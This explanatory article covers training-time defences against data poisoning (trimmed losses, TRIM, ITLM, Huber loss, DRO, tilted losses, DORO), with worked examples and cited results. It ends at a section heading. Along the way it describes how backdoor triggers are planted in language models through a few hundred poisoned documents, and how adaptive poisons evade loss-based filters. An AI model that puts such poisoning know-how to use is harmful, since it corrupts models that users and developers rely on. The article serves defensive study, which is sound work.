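# Adversarial training and robust loss functions as defences against data poisoning

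## How poisoned data enters training, and what a defence can change

In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the model. Developers can clean the dataset before training, inspect and repair the model afterwards, or change the training procedure so that poisoned examples do less damage. Adversarial training and robust loss functions take the last approach. They keep most or all of the data and change the quantity that training minimises.

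Attackers can poison training data because developers collect it from sources that strangers can contribute to. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens (word fragments) in Wikipedia, which would be roughly 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. Attackers might also infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that turns a general model into an assistant, but researchers have studied that route less.

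### What training minimises

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label. The per-example loss measures how badly the current model fits one training example. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training label, so the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 3.00 for 0.05. Language models use the same loss, with the next token as the label.

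Training looks for the parameters $\theta$, the model's adjustable numbers, that make the mean loss over all $N$ examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \ell_i(\theta) = -\ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its label. An optimiser processes the data in small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which the mean loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction.

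Every example gets the same weight, $1/N$, whoever wrote it. Suppose an attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the training set, the contamination fraction. The mean loss then splits into a clean part and a poisoned part, and so does its gradient:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta).$$

The clean gradient is zero at the parameters that fit the clean data best, so only $\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}}$ remains. Unless that is also zero, the optimiser moves in the direction that reduces the poison loss, however small $\alpha$ is, and it settles only where the clean and poison terms of the gradient cancel.

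A small $\alpha$ can do a lot of damage if the poisons pull very hard. For example, suppose the model is a single number fitted to ten sensor readings with squared error as the loss. If all ten readings are 10, the best fit is 10. If an attacker replaces one of them with 110, the best fit becomes 20. An attack with a small $\alpha$ can also succeed with a weak pull if the clean data barely pull the other way. If no clean photograph has a yellow square in its corner, changing how the model responds to yellow squares barely raises the loss on the clean examples.

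Measurements on language models fit the yellow-square case. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a chosen string of text with gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to teach the model this pairing, though 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Clean text that never contains the string dilutes the poison but does not contradict it. This probably explains only part of the result, since larger models also learn from fewer examples.

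### Availability, targeted and backdoor attacks

An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, in the worst case so much that its owner has to stop using it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives spam filters as an early case. Nelson and colleagues wrote spam messages containing long runs of words used in legitimate email. A filter trained on those messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate email. The owner of such a filter can at least detect the damage, because it shows up in routine accuracy figures.

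A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input, which the attacker leaves unmodified. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) chose a photograph of an otter as the target. They then slightly altered 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The altered images were of Labrador retrievers and still looked like them. A network trained from scratch on the whole dataset classified the otter as a dog. The attack used gradient matching, in which the poisoned images change the network's parameters during training as a mislabelled copy of the otter photograph would. Such attacks leave accuracy on other images almost unchanged, so routine accuracy tests don't reveal them.

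A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as an image patch or a phrase. In the standard example, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put other images with the patch into that class. In the language-model experiments above, the trigger was the chosen string and the attacker's answer was gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor planted through web text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, can survive later training on clean data.

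Researchers disagree on these names. Souly and colleagues call their gibberish attack "denial of service", which elsewhere means an availability attack, although their model writes normally until the trigger appears. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) classes backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. In practice, a targeted attack works on one unmodified input, while a backdoor works on many inputs, but only when they contain the trigger.

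Poisons also differ in their labels. Write $(x, y)$ for a clean image with its correct label, and $\hat{x}$ for the image after the attacker has altered it. A wrong-label poison is $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$, where the attacker has also chosen $\hat{y}$. A clean-label poison is $(\hat{x}, y)$, and a human checker would agree with its label. BadNets used wrong labels and *Witches' Brew* used clean ones. Clean-label attacks matter because attackers often cannot choose the labels. NIST gives the example of a malware database, where an attacker can submit a file but antivirus tools then label it. A clean-label backdoor usually needs more poisons than a wrong-label one. The increase is greater for availability attacks, whose clean-label versions, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), assume an attacker who controls a much larger part of the training set while changing each example only slightly.

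The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that the attacker may make to each input. In the otter experiment, $\varepsilon$ was 8, so no pixel value could change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Not every paper uses the symbol this way. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) use it for the contamination fraction.

### Judging a defence

Two numbers measure how well a defence works. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model gives the attacker's answer; for a backdoor, the attempts are test inputs with the trigger added. Clean accuracy is accuracy on untampered test inputs. Both are needed because a defence can stop a backdoor by ruining the model. When Abad and colleagues re-ran a selection of backdoor defences on ImageNet, all but one of those that ran either left the attack success rate high or pushed clean accuracy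 close to zero. The exception filters the data before training. Of the 183 defence papers they reviewed, published between 2018 and 2025, fewer than half report clean accuracy.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence in use. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the 183 papers considered one. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (thumbnail photographs in ten classes), and only about a fifth on ImageNet. So a low attack success rate in this literature often means that a known attack failed on small images.

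Adaptive attacks are a particular problem for any defence that looks for odd examples. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, argue that an attacker can make poisons that score low on whatever measure of oddness a filter uses. The same argument applies when that measure is the loss.

### Four things a defence can change

Most of the defences that act during training fit into one objective, a generalisation of the mean loss above:

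$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le c.$$

The model's output is $f_\theta$. Each example has a weight $w_i$; $\ell$ is the loss function; $\delta_i$ is a change that the defender makes to the input; and $C(\theta)$ measures how closely the model fits its data, with $c$ as the limit. The four parts have these settings:

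| Part | Ordinary training | Defences that alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w_i$ | $1/N$ for every example | Trimmed losses drop the worst-fitting examples; distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives them more weight; other filters set weights by how fast the loss falls, or by gradients |
| Loss function $\ell$ | $-\ln p$ | Noise-robust losses reduce the pull of examples whose labels look wrong |
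| Input changes $\delta_i$ | Zero | Adversarial training uses the most harmful change within a budget; adversarial poisoning training uses simulated poisons |
| Limit $c$ | None | Clipped or noisy gradients, and other bounds on how closely the model may fit |

The weights can change during training. A trimmed loss adds up the loss over only the fraction of examples that the model currently fits best, so an example can drop out in one round and return in the next. DRO, which trains for the worst case over a set of data distributions near the observed one, instead gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly. A weight can also be negative, in which case the optimiser pushes the model to fit that example worse.

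For the input changes, somebody has to choose $\delta_i$. In adversarial training the defender picks the value that raises the loss most, and then trains the model to cope with it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against inputs tampered with at test time, after the model has been trained. Poisoning complicates this defence because a training example $x_i$ may already contain the attacker's change when the defender adds the perturbation $\delta_i$. A defender who knew the attacker's change could subtract it, but in practice the defender knows neither the change nor the attacker's target.

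The limit on fitting is the most loosely defined of the four parts. Differentially private training, the best-known example, clips gradients and adds noise to them so that no small group of examples can change the model much. This restricts the optimiser's steps without explicitly bounding the final parameters, but the purpose is the same. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues found that strong differential privacy was the only existing defence that even partly weakened their attack. It also lowers accuracy on clean data.

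An adaptive attacker can write the whole objective into the attack. For a target input $x^{t}$ and a desired wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$, the attacker looks for changes $\Delta$ to the training data that solve

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta(\Delta)}(x^{t}),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad \theta(\Delta) = \text{the parameters that training produces on the poisoned data}.$$

Geiping and colleagues formulate the attacker's problem for a victim who minimises the mean loss. If the defender trims or uses a different loss function, the attacker substitutes the defender's objective and solves the problem again. Solving it exactly is infeasible for a deep network because it requires differentiating through the entire training run, so attackers use approximations. A defence may withstand attacks only because nobody has yet found a good approximation for it.

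### A batch of ten examples

In this invented example, a classifier is learning to tell cats from dogs, and its next batch holds ten photographs. Six show common breeds and two show rare ones, all correctly labelled. One shows a dog that a careless annotator labelled "cat". The last shows a dog that an attacker labelled "cat", with a yellow square in the corner as the trigger. The figures are from a point in training after the model has learned the trigger.

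| Examples | Probability given to the training label | Loss each | Loss in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six common clean | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Two rare clean | 0.20 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| One mislabelled | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One backdoored | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The losses add up to 6.90, so the mean is 0.69. About 90% of the total comes from the two rare breeds and the annotator's mistake, and the backdoored photograph contributes 0.3%. (One poison in ten is a far higher contamination fraction than the attacks above needed; a lower one would make its share smaller still.)

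Earlier in training, the last photograph had a high loss, like any other mislabelled dog. The optimiser reduced that loss by training the model to answer "cat" when a photograph contains the yellow square. No other photograph in the batch has the square, so averaging over the batch does not push the model to unlearn the rule. Training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a language model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

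Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe trimmed, noise-robust and reweighted losses as ways to limit the influence of examples that have a high loss or look inconsistent. They also judge most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoors, citing papers from 2021 and 2022. The poison in the invented batch has a wrong label, which should make it easier to catch, but the photographs with high losses are still not the poisoned one. Removing the backdoored photograph raises the mean loss from 0.69 for the full batch to 0.76 for the remaining nine.

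## Trimmed losses that leave out the worst-fitting examples

Trimming began in statistics as a way to cope with faulty measurements. In 1984 Peter Rousseeuw introduced least trimmed squares, which fits a model to only the $k$ data points it can fit best. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the model's prediction. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of all squared residuals, while least trimmed squares minimises the sum of only the $k$ smallest, so the other points have no influence on the fit.

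In the sensor example, where an attacker changed one of ten readings from 10 to 110, ordinary least squares gave 20. Least trimmed squares with $k = 9$ gives 10, because the nine unaltered readings are the only set of nine that it can fit perfectly.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must replace to move the estimate as far as they like. For ordinary least squares a single point is enough, so the breakdown point shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. For least trimmed squares it can reach one half. Suppose $k = 6$ in the sensor example. An attacker who replaces four readings does not move the fit, because six genuine readings remain and fit perfectly. If the attacker replaces five, every set of six contains at least one false reading, and a large enough false value can move the fit anywhere. If the attacker replaces more than half the data, no method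 can identify the genuine readings from the data alone.

A breakdown point of one half requires discarding almost half of the data. For $N$ points and $d$ features, *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) gives $\lfloor (N+d+1)/2 \rfloor$ as the lower limit for $k$, the number of points kept. This loses precision, because the method discards $N-k$ points even if all of them are good. Trimming less gives less protection, and with $k = 9$, two false readings are enough to break the sensor estimate. The breakdown point also measures only resistance to unlimited damage, so an attacker who shifts a predicted drug dose by 30% has not broken the estimator in this sense.

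### Choosing the parameters and the examples together

The same idea works with any per-example loss. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, define the trimmed-loss estimator as a joint choice of parameters $\theta$ and a subset $S$ of the training examples. If $q$ is the fraction of examples to keep, then

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \min_{S:\,|S| = \lfloor qN \rfloor}\; \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(\theta).$$

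In the general objective from the previous section, this means giving $\lfloor qN \rfloor$ examples equal weight and all others zero weight.

Choosing the subset and fitting the parameters are each manageable alone. If the parameters are fixed, the best subset consists of the examples with the lowest losses, which we can find by sorting. If the subset is fixed, ordinary training finds the parameters, exactly in linear regression and approximately in a deep network. Solving for both together is hard because the parameters determine which examples fit worst, and the choice of examples determines the parameters. Trying every subset is infeasible because there are more than $10^{139}$ ways to drop 100 examples out of 1,000.

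Minimising a trimmed loss exactly is NP-hard even for linear regression, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) report in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* that earlier exact solvers based on integer optimisation handle about 100 points and 10 features. Their own solver handles synthetic problems with 5,000 points and 20 features, and comes within 1% of a proven optimum in one minute. Its worst-case computation still grows roughly as $N^{d+1}$, which rules out anything like a neural network. Practitioners therefore use heuristics, which can end far from the optimum. These heuristic solutions may not have the attractive statistical properties of the exact least trimmed squares solution.

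Meng and colleagues study a variant that adds a fixed penalty $\mu$ to the objective for each dropped point instead of fixing the number to drop. Dropping a point with residual $r$ then lowers the objective whenever $\tfrac12 r^2$ exceeds $\mu$. Giving dropped points zero weight is therefore equivalent to keeping every point and changing the loss function so that each point's loss is capped at $\mu$.

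### The Huber loss as a softer alternative

Peter Huber's loss function, from 1964, keeps every example and limits how hard a distant one can pull. For a threshold $h$,

$$H(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le h,\\[2pt] h|r| - \tfrac12 h^2 & \text{if } |r| > h. \end{cases}$$

The Huber loss equals the squared loss up to a threshold $h$ and grows linearly with slope $h$ beyond it. A reading 100 units from the estimate therefore affects it no more than a reading at distance $h$. With $h = 1$, the nine genuine sensor readings and the false one give an estimate of 10.11, compared with 20 for least squares and 10 for least trimmed squares.

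The Huber loss is convex, so a linear model trained with it has no false minima where the optimiser could get stuck. But outliers still influence the fit, however large their errors. In a regression with several features, the gradient for one example is the slope of the loss multiplied by the input, and the Huber threshold limits only the slope. An attacker who chooses the input as well as the output can therefore increase the gradient by choosing a large input.

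### TRIM: trimming for poisoned linear regression

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, applied trimming to availability attacks on linear regression. Their defence, TRIM, assumes that an attacker has added $p$ poisons to $n$ clean examples and that the defender knows $p$. It works as follows:

1. Pick $n$ of the $n+p$ examples at random and fit the model to them.
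2. Compute the residuals of all $n+p$ examples under that model.
3. Keep the $n$ examples with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

The procedure must stop, because neither selecting nor refitting can raise the trimmed loss and there are only finitely many subsets. In the experiments it took at most a few dozen rounds. But it may stop at a local minimum, where neither step lowers the loss but a quite different subset would.

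Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound for the global minimum. For regression without a penalty on large coefficients, the reasoning is short. The $n$ clean examples are one possible subset, so the best trimmed loss can be no higher than the loss of a model fitted to the clean data alone. At most $p$ of the kept examples are poisons, so at least $n-p$ are clean. Spreading the same total loss over those $n-p$ examples gives

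$$\text{mean squared error on } n-p \text{ clean examples} \;\le\; \frac{n}{n-p} \times \text{mean squared error of the clean fit}.$$

With one poison for every five clean examples, a contamination fraction of one sixth, the factor is 1.25. The bound holds however the attacker designs the poisons. However, the fit may drop up to $p$ clean examples, which the bound does not cover, and the model can be badly wrong on them. Jagielski and colleagues argue that a subset of the clean data behaves like the whole when $p$ is small. That would be a safe assumption for a random subset, but the fit determines which clean examples stay.

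TRIM was tested on 1,400 records from each of three datasets: doses of warfarin (a blood thinner), interest rates on loans, and house prices. The attack optimised the inputs of the poisons, and usually the outputs too, to do the most harm. On the house data, it raised the mean squared error of ridge regression, a standard linear method, to 60 times its unpoisoned value. Huber regression's error was even higher, at 3.28 times that of the undefended model. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of its unpoisoned value on all three datasets, for both regression methods tested.

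Jagielski and colleagues attribute Huber regression's failure to poisons that resemble the clean data. The resemblance can't have been complete, since TRIM sorts examples by residual and still neutralised the attack. Most of the harmful poisons must have been far from the line that fits the clean data, even if they were close to the line fitted to the poisoned data. The attack also targeted a model without TRIM. Later attackers built poisons with low loss, which this kind of filter keeps.

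Huber regression did much better in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020). The paper's attack copies records from a similar dataset and moves each output to the opposite end of the permitted range. On the warfarin data, 2% of such poisons raised the median error of seven regression methods from 8.49 to 11.07, but that of Huber regression only from 8.40 to 8.46. These poisons have ordinary inputs and very large residuals. The Huber loss was designed for that kind of error, which probably explains the difference between the two results.

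### Iterative trimmed loss minimisation

Shen and Sanghavi extended the alternation between selecting and fitting to neural networks, in a method called iterative trimmed loss minimisation (ITLM). They tracked training accuracy on four corrupted datasets, including one with random label errors and one with a backdoor. In each, the model was more accurate on the clean examples than on the bad ones during the early passes through the data. ITLM relies on this gap, which can close later because a large network can fit all the examples, including the bad ones.

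The defender chooses the fraction $q$ to keep and the number of rounds. The method then runs as follows:

1. Train a first model on all the data.
2. Compute the current loss of every example, including those dropped in earlier rounds.
3. Keep the fraction $q$ with the lowest losses.
4. Train on the kept examples only. For deep networks, Shen and Sanghavi restart from random parameters each time, so that the new model does not inherit what the old one learned from bad examples.
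5. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out.

In the CIFAR-10 image-classification experiments, each of the first four rounds stops training early, before the network has had time to fit the bad examples, and keeps the examples with the lowest loss under this partly trained model. Later rounds train the network fully.

#### The guarantee for linear regression

Shen and Sanghavi prove that the method works in a much simpler setting. Clean examples follow a linear rule with true parameters $\theta^*$, plus random noise of size $\sigma$. Bad examples have arbitrary outputs but unaltered inputs. The clean fraction, $1-\alpha$, must exceed a threshold that the theorem leaves unspecified, and the dataset must be large relative to the number of features. The defender must also keep a fraction $q < 1-\alpha$ of the examples, because keeping more than $1-\alpha$ would include some bad ones even if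 the ranking were perfect.

Under these conditions, and with high probability, each round satisfies an inequality that simplifies to

$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\|\theta_t - \theta^*\| + C\sigma,$$

where $C$ does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows. Without noise, the distance to the truth at least halves in every round. With noise, the bound levels off at $2C\sigma$.

More data does not remove this remaining error, so the estimate is statistically inconsistent. Simulations confirmed that the algorithm causes this, rather than a weakness in the proof. With large noise, a model fitted only to the clean examples kept improving as the sample grew, while ITLM did not. With small noise, the two were hard to tell apart below about 25,000 examples. A likely reason is that some false outputs lie close to the model's predictions while some clean ones lie far away, and a larger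 sample contains more of both.

The theorem's restriction to corrupted outputs matters more for poisoning, because it excludes clean-label poisons and backdoors, which both alter inputs. Methods that also allow for corrupted inputs, such as SEVER, which filters examples by their gradients, usually need much more computation.

#### Experiments on wrong labels and on a backdoor

The first CIFAR-10 experiments concern wrong labels with no attacker involved. Shen and Sanghavi gave 40% of the images systematic errors, so that all the mislabelled images of one class received the same wrong label. This misleads a classifier more than random errors do. They set the kept fraction five percentage points below the true clean fraction. A 16-layer network reached a test accuracy of 62.03% with ordinary training, 81.01% with ITLM, and 90.14% when trained on only the correctly labelled images. Trimming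 recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. With 10% systematic errors, the three accuracies were 86.63%, 90.00% and 91.74%.

Repeating the trimming improves accuracy considerably. On a small sample of MNIST with 40% systematic errors, one round raised accuracy from 66.69% to 74.29%, and five rounds raised it to 84.98%.

The backdoor experiment used CIFAR-10 images from one class, marked with an X or L shape and labelled as another class. The poisoned images equalled 5% of the target class, or about 0.5% of the training set. ITLM kept 98% of the examples and ran for four rounds with early stopping and one full round. Across four class pairs, the attack success rate fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, and clean accuracy stayed close to 90%.

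This is a strong result against a known attack, but it depends on timing. Shen and Sanghavi report that without early stopping "the performance is poor", though they give no figures. ITLM has to rank the examples while the marked images still have a high loss. Other work suggests that this period can be short or absent. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) cites a 2021 finding by Li and colleagues that backdoored examples typically have a lower training loss than clean ones. The fraction of poisoned examples may explain part of the conflict, since *BackdoorBench* (2024) found a wider gap of this kind at higher fractions, and 0.5% is low.

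### The cost of misjudging the contamination fraction

TRIM needs to know how many poisons there are, and ITLM must keep a smaller fraction of the data than the fraction that is clean. A real defender knows neither the number of poisons nor the clean fraction. Müller and colleagues criticise the original tests of TRIM for giving it the correct number of poisons. They poisoned the warfarin, loan and house data at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The test error was lowest at the correct guess and rose on either side of it. A guess that is too low leaves poisons in the training set, while one that is too high makes TRIM discard clean examples, and the remaining data no longer represent the cases the model will meet.

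Shen and Sanghavi tested guesses that trim too much, again on the small MNIST sample. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Share of correct labels | No trimming | Keep 5 points less than the clean share | Keep 10 points less | Keep 15 points less | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, systematic errors | 66.69 | 84.98 | 85.91 | 79.80 | 92.44 |
| 90%, systematic errors | 92.35 | 92.68 | 91.10 | 90.62 | 93.20 |
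| 30%, random errors | 80.87 | 84.54 | 80.39 | 68.00 | 91.37 |

When 40% of the labels are systematically wrong, trimming with even a poor guess is far better than not trimming. When 10% are wrong, trimming gains at most a third of a percentage point, and trimming with a guess that is ten points off loses more than that. In the last row, trimming with the worst guess keeps only 15% of the data and scores almost 13 points lower than ordinary training.

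Trimming can also worsen results when the data is clean. Nakamura, Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization in network optimization via trimmed stochastic gradient descent with noisy label*, dropped the examples with the highest and lowest losses from each batch of correctly labelled MNIST digits. The network ended with higher training and test losses than ordinary training produced. Because they trimmed both ends, the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from dropping the high-loss examples.

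Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing the fraction by cross-validation, which means trying several values and seeing which model does best on held-out examples. Müller and colleagues object that, without a separate clean dataset, the held-out examples contain poisons too. This is especially serious for a backdoor, because a model that has learned the trigger will score better on held-out poisons than one that has not. Cross-validation is more plausible for random label errors, since memorising random mistakes doesn't improve a model's score on held-out data.

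Müller and colleagues propose iTrim, which runs TRIM with increasing guesses of the share of poisoned examples and records the training loss for each. In their tests, the loss fell steeply as long as poisons remained and then almost levelled off. iTrim picks the first guess at which the loss changes by less than a small threshold. On the poisoned warfarin data, this reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, close to the clean value of 8.49. Across 26 datasets, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. However, the point where the loss levels off is clear only because these poisons have far higher losses than the clean examples, and it would be harder to identify if the poisons had moderate losses.

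Even a reasonable guess may not help if the first model fits the unwanted data better than the wanted data. Shen and Sanghavi also applied ITLM to a generative network, which learns to produce images like those it was trained on. They mixed handwritten digits, the wanted data, with pictures of clothing. When clothing made up 30% of the mixture, digits made up 97% of the selected images after five rounds. At 40% clothing, the method began to filter out the digits instead, even though this contamination was below the one-half limit that applies to exact least trimmed squares in regression.

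### Trimming the batch of ten

In the invented batch of cats and dogs, the annotator's mistake has the highest loss, 3.00. Trimming one example removes it, as intended, and the mean loss of the other nine falls from 0.69 to 0.43. The two rare breeds have the next highest losses, at 1.61 each. Trimming three examples removes them as well and lowers the mean to 0.10. The backdoored photograph, with a loss of 0.02, stays in and is now one of seven examples instead of one of ten.

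Trimming the two worst-fitting examples before the model learned the yellow square might have removed both mislabelled dogs. It might equally have removed the rare breeds, because a new model also fits unusual photographs badly. The next model would then have no rare breeds to learn from, so it would probably fit them just as badly, and the next round would drop them again.

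## Why distributionally robust training and outlier robustness pull in opposite directions

Trimming three photographs from the batch of cats and dogs removed both rare breeds along with the annotator's mistake. A developer whose users own many rare dogs would want the opposite, a model that improves on the photographs it fits worst. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains for this. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as a search for the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a family of distributions consistent with the available information:

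$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{B}(\hat P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Here $\hat P$ is the training set with weight $1/N$ on every example, and $\mathcal{B}(\hat P)$ contains the distributions close to it. The measure of closeness determines what the worst-case distribution can look like. Some measures compare only the weights, so the worst-case distribution can differ from $\hat P$ only in the weights on existing examples. The Wasserstein distance measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another, so the worst-case distribution can also contain altered examples, which connects DRO to adversarial training.

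### Training on the worst fraction

The simplest reweighting rule puts a cap on each weight. If no example may have more than $1/(\beta N)$, for some share $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the inner problem is

$$\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\beta N}, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The maximum gives the full $1/(\beta N)$ to the example with the highest loss, then to the next highest, and so on. The total weight runs out after $\beta N$ examples. The result is the mean loss of the worst-fitting share $\beta$, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). An equivalent formula is easier to optimise:

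$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \eta,\, 0\big) \Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the share $\beta$ of examples with the highest losses from the rest. Examples with losses below $\eta$ contribute nothing to the gradient.

CVaR is attractive because it protects groups that nobody has labelled. $\text{CVaR}_\beta$ is the mean loss on the worst share $\beta$ of the data, so no group that makes up at least that share can have a higher mean loss. Reducing $\text{CVaR}_\beta$ therefore lowers an upper bound on the mean loss of every such group.

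A common variant, χ²-DRO, limits the total squared deviation from equal weights instead of capping each weight. Above a threshold, an example's weight grows linearly with its loss. With the limit set to match $\beta$, the χ² objective is never lower than $\text{CVaR}_\beta$, so the ceiling still holds.

In the batch of ten, CVaR over the worst 30% averages the losses on the mislabelled dog and the two rare breeds, which gives $(3.00 + 1.61 + 1.61)/3 = 2.07$. The matching χ² objective is 2.71, with 79% of the weight on the mislabelled dog. Both methods give the backdoored photograph no weight, because the model already fits it. Earlier in training, when that photograph's loss was still high, either method would probably have given it extra weight and taught the model the trigger sooner.

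### The same weights, with a minimum in place of the maximum

A trimmed loss that keeps a fraction $q$ of the examples solves almost the same problem as CVaR. It caps each weight at $1/(qN)$ and uses the weights that minimise the total loss, whereas CVaR uses those that maximise it. In the batch of ten, CVaR at 30% is the mean loss of the three photographs that trimming discards.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to whether the data change before or after training. DRO guards against a change after training, when users' data turn out to differ from the training data. The developer can't see this change in advance, so preparing for the worst makes sense. Classical robust statistics deals with contamination that happened before training. The statistician sees the contaminated data and can be optimistic about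 undoing the damage, which leads to a minimum over possible clean versions of the data.

Data poisoning happens before training, so this reasoning favours the optimistic approach. But a developer can face both problems at once, when the training set contains poisons and rare breeds are more common among users than in the training photographs.

### Moving between the two with one parameter

Tilted losses include both approaches in a single formula. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the mean loss with

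$$\tilde R(t;\theta) = \frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}\Big).$$

The gradient of this loss is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\ell_j(\theta)}}.$$

As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary mean. A large positive tilt approaches the highest loss in the dataset, and a large negative tilt approaches the lowest. For the batch of ten, the weights are:

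| Examples | $t=-2$ | $t=0$ | $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six common clean | 82% | 60% | 2% |
| Two rare clean | 1% | 20% | 11% |
| One mislabelled | 0.04% | 10% | 87% |
| One backdoored | 16% | 10% | 0.2% |

A negative tilt gives almost no weight to the annotator's mistake, but it also gives almost none to the rare breeds, and it gives the backdoored photograph more weight than ordinary training does.

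All the outlier experiments in the 2020 paper used $t=-2$. One task was to predict the activity of chemical compounds after random numbers had replaced some of the target values. With 40% of the targets replaced, the root mean squared error on clean test data was 2.83 for least squares, 1.78 for the Huber loss and 1.10 for the tilted loss. A model fitted to only the clean examples reached 1.07. With 80% replaced, the error was 1.68 for the tilted loss and 4.74 for both least squares and Huber. The gain was smaller for image classification on CIFAR-10, where accuracy with 40% noise rose from 71.9% to 76.8%. Training on only the clean examples gave 82.0%.

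Li, Beirami and colleagues point out that their outliers are random and not adversarial, which lets a method recover the clean pattern even when most of the data is noise. Random errors have no consistent pattern, but an attacker can give poisoned examples one, so these results may not carry over to poisoning.

The right sign for the tilt depends on why the training data differ from the data the model will be used on. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) derives a rule that makes the tilt more negative as the two distributions move apart. This is sensible if outliers cause the difference. Having too few training examples of some group also increases the distance between the distributions, but that group needs a positive tilt.

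### DORO: trim first, then train on the worst of the rest

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, combine trimming with DRO. Their method, distributional and outlier robust optimization, needs two settings: the share $\beta$ of worst-fitting examples to concentrate on, and a guess $\hat\alpha$ of the contamination fraction. For each batch it works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example and sort the examples by loss.
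2. Set aside the fraction $\hat\alpha$ with the highest losses.
3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that minimises the CVaR or χ² formula on the remaining examples.
4. Take one gradient step to reduce the resulting loss.

Unlike iterative trimming, DORO never retrains the model from scratch. In the batch of ten, it can discard the mislabelled dog and then average the losses of the two next-worst examples, which gives 1.61. Those two are the rare breeds, so the method does what the developer hoped. It succeeds because the mislabelled dog happens to have a higher loss than the rare breeds. If a rare breed had the highest loss instead, DORO would discard it and concentrate on the wrong label.

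#### Why ordinary DRO failed on COMPAS

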